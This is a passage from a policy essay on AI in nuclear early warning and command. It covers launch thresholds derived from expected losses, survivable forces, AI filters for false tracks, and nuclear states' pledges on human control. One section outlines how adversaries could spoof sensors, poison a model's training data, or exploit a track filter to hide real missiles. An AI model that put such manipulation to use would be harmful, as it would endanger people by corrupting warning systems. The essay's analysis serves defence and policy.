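Warning crews see many false alarms and no nuclear attacks, so they can learn from experience how often a system raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real attack. Horowitz does see one advantage in slightly too much distrust, because it protects crews against automation bias when they look for missile attacks.

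### When to act before an attack is confirmed

Suppose an alarm sounds, and leaders can launch now or wait for confirmation. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the loss from launching on a false alarm, and *M* the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real.

- Launching is a mistake if there is no attack, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × F.
- Waiting is a mistake if there is an attack, so its expected loss is *p* × M.

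The damage that a real attack does in either case cancels out. Launching has the lower expected loss if *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F. The two losses are equal at the threshold *p\**:

**p\* = F ÷ (F + M)**

This rule also gave the thresholds for striking North Korea first and for sheltering at the air base. The threshold is again 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, if F equals M, and 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, if F is ten times M.

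M covers only what a prompt launch would save, mainly the missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos and perhaps the leaders' last chance to give an order. Some planners would add the enemy weapons that a prompt launch might destroy before they are used. It is easy to overestimate M by including all the harm from a nuclear attack, but a launch does not stop warheads that are already on their way, so most of the deaths they cause would happen either way. F, however, includes all the harm from a nuclear war that need not have happened.

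In odds, the threshold is simply F to M. Bayes' rule then gives the strength of evidence that a launch would require:

**likelihood ratio needed = (F ÷ M) ÷ prior odds**

The table uses a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

| Loss from a false alarm, compared with the loss from waiting | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 99 |
| Ten times as great | 91% | 990 |
| A hundred times as great | 99% | 9,900 |

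The hypothetical warning system with a ratio of 95 would not justify a launch in any row. Two such systems that fail independently have a joint ratio of 9,025, which is enough for the second row but not the third. Nobody can measure F or M, and a president may refuse on moral grounds to launch at any probability. The formula is still useful because it shows that the decision depends on more than the quality of the evidence.

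M also depends on how long leaders wait. When the missiles are twenty minutes away, waiting five more minutes does little harm, so the threshold for launching at once is very high. The threshold falls as the last chance to launch approaches.

### Forces that can survive a first strike

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Submarines at sea usually provide it, because they are hard to find.

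Two hypothetical countries both put F at 100. Country A keeps all its nuclear missiles in silos that an attack could destroy, and puts M at 100. Country B also has missiles on submarines, and puts M at 10. In both countries, a warning and a radar contact make an attack 65% likely. That is above A's threshold of 50%, so its leaders launch, but below B's threshold of 91%, so its leaders wait. If the alarm is false, A has started a nuclear war, although its officers judged the evidence just as well as B's did.

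Better use of AI advice would not have saved A, because 65% was a sound estimate. A needed forces that let it tolerate a 35% chance that the alarm was false. This is why Lin argues that anyone judging the risks of AI in nuclear command must also consider the country's forces and plans. For example, a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would not need to launch on a warning. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

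Horowitz extends the argument to the decision to adopt AI. Countries that are confident in their second-strike capability should feel less need for fast but unreliable automation, while those that fear losing their weapons, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find it tempting. If Horowitz is right, a large M both lowers a country's threshold for acting on an alarm and encourages it to adopt systems that raise more false alarms.

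Horowitz acknowledges that this prediction has little evidence behind it yet. The Soviet Union doesn't fit it neatly, because it had submarines and thousands of warheads but still built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would have passed on launch authority if the general staff stopped responding after an attack. Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody is left to order their launch, so a state's confidence that it can retaliate depends on its command posts and communications as well as its submarines. Perimeter could also have made waiting safer, since Soviet leaders who trusted it would have had less reason to launch quickly.

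AI may weaken the confidence on which the argument depends. Software that combines data from drones and underwater sensors could help an opponent find mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike possible. A launcher can move while the attacker's missile is in the air, and sensors at sea need a lot of power and have trouble communicating. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of a first strike could make countries quick to launch their own weapons even if the fear were unjustified. Leaders' decisions in a crisis therefore depend on what they believe M to be.

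### Using AI to find faults and false tracks

AI could also improve the warnings themselves by spotting failing sensors and false tracks. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to deliberate, which would make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

The benefit could be large. Suppose that in 1979 software had removed 90% of false alarms and 5% of any real attacks. American officers would have held about eight conferences on possible threats to North America that year instead of 78, and the odds that any remaining alarm was real would have been 9.5 times as high (0.95 ÷ 0.10). But the officers would have had only a tenth of the practice in dismissing false alarms, and the software would have hidden one real attack in 20. It would therefore be safer for the software to mark a track as doubtful than to delete it.

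By Lin's criteria for choosing such uses, AI is less risky where mistakes do little harm, where businesses already use something similar, and where people have time to review the output. It also helps if they can check the output against a known truth, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if a separate mechanism can limit the damage from a failure. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. A tool that looks for faulty sensors meets several, because engineers can test it on sensors they have deliberately broken and crews can carry on without it. A system that decides whether a nuclear attack is under way meets hardly any. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones.

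Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for instance by helping to check who is fit to handle nuclear weapons and who is trying to enter a storage site. These uses are worthwhile, but they protect against unauthorised people rather than false beliefs.

According to Lin, an AI system that combined all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. This is probably right for a system that received its data through NORAD's computer. A system at Strategic Air Command that also read the direct satellite and radar feeds could have detected that these feeds contradicted NORAD's data, as the officers did. The outcome depends on which data the AI receives and whether its designers built it to check for disagreement between them.

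### Short flights, deception and an opponent in the dark

Short flight times put more pressure on people than on forces that can survive an attack. Leaders who can retaliate after the warheads land do not have to decide before then, unless the attack might kill them or cut them off from their forces. AI can shorten the analysis, but it cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Lin's condition that people need time for review rules out relying on AI in the most hurried decisions. This condition is sensible, but the countries with the least time are the most tempted to ignore it.

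Deception weakens AI advice more than ordinary error does. An opponent or a third party could feed false signals to a sensor, corrupt a model's training data, or break into the system. If there were a 5% chance that someone was faking an attack, the hypothetical system's false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 6%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 95 to 16.

Most attackers would rather hide a real attack than fake one. A filter for false tracks would be an obvious target, because an attacker who learned what it discards could try to make real missiles look like that. The attacker could also set off harmless alarms for weeks, which might lead a crew to ignore the real one. Separate sensors help against both tricks, because the attacker would have to fool each sensor in a way that matched the others. Survivable forces help even when the deception works, because leaders lose less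 by waiting.

The hardest problem is that an opponent may not know how a country judges its warnings. B's leaders may privately require 91% before they launch, but an opponent who thinks they would act at 50% has more reason to fear them, and perhaps to strike first. Lin's advice on choosing safer uses of AI has the same limitation, since an opponent cannot see the restraint. The opponent cannot see a better false-track filter either, and may take news that a country has put AI into its warning system as a sign of a step towards automation.

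Announcing a high threshold could help, but A could hardly risk it, because A would be telling the opponent that a sudden attack might destroy its missiles before it fired them. B can be open about its doubts and say that it will wait, because its forces are survivable and it could still retaliate later.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects nuclear-armed states' statements about human control. India restated its position at the United Nations in October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

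| Date | Who | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
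| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |
| October 2026 | India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Western text of 2022 also covers the information leading up to it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement. The two governments published the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, which was still an achievement in nuclear diplomacy with China.

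In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

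No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The votes show how unwilling these governments are to let others write the rules. They are not evidence that the governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons, since most had already endorsed human control in some form.

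Later meetings have not changed this. The first UN gathering on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*), but it settled little. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons warned about AI in command and early-warning systems and called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

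### Who decides, and on what advice

These texts specify who must decide, but not how that person should judge the advice or what else they must be able to see. Lin describes a chain in which AI processes all the satellite and radar data and sends the president a high-confidence recommendation. The chain satisfies most of the promises because a human makes the decision, but the president has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

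The phrase "informing and executing" comes closer to covering advice, because it could require a person at the warning stage as well as at the end. But someone who merely forwards the machine's conclusion would arguably satisfy it. The Arms Control Association finds that there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

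Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", because they at least prompt people to ask what the human is supposed to do. Russia opposes that phrase in international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition. The objection has some merit, but negotiators could answer it by writing a definition.

The 2023 Political Declaration does address how people judge AI advice, since it asks states to train them. But Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, notes that its passage on nuclear weapons was cut after the first draft. Nothing in the American promises forbids US Strategic Command from relying on AI, and Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the command's head telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission.

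### Proposals to close the gap

Current proposals approach the problem from different sides.

- Kimball wants governments to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, and to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets before or during a war.
- Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to report regularly to an international group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command.
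- Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would tell one another about such systems, so that an accident is less likely to look like an attack.
- The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

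Disconnecting AI from the launch system would prevent a software error from firing a missile, but a president could still order a launch because of false advice. Giving up prompt retaliation would reduce that risk more, since leaders who plan to wait have time to check the advice. However, giving it up would be dangerous for a country like A unless its forces were better protected. An incidents agreement would help mainly with misread alerts and accidental clashes, and Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime.

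Regular reports could address the AI's advice directly if the experts asked how many separate sensors must agree before a warning reaches the president, whether anyone in the chain sees the data without the AI's conclusion, and how often crews caught planted errors in tests. Governments will not want to reveal everything, because the answers could help an attacker. Horowitz raises the same difficulty about sharing information on military AI in general.

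Lin doubts that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command can work, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing its code, which a government could easily disguise. This is a serious objection to a ban on AI that hunts submarines, since a country gains by cheating while others comply. The objection is weaker for safeguards against false warnings, such as giving crews a separate sensor line. A country benefits from that safeguard even if its opponent does not adopt it, so it can act without waiting for a treaty.

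To reassure the opponent, a government has to show it evidence. Governments already invite foreign observers to some military exercises, and they could let these observers watch an exercise in which a crew receives a false warning from AI and cancels it. The observers would not need to see any code. However, they could not be sure that the crew would do the same in a real crisis.
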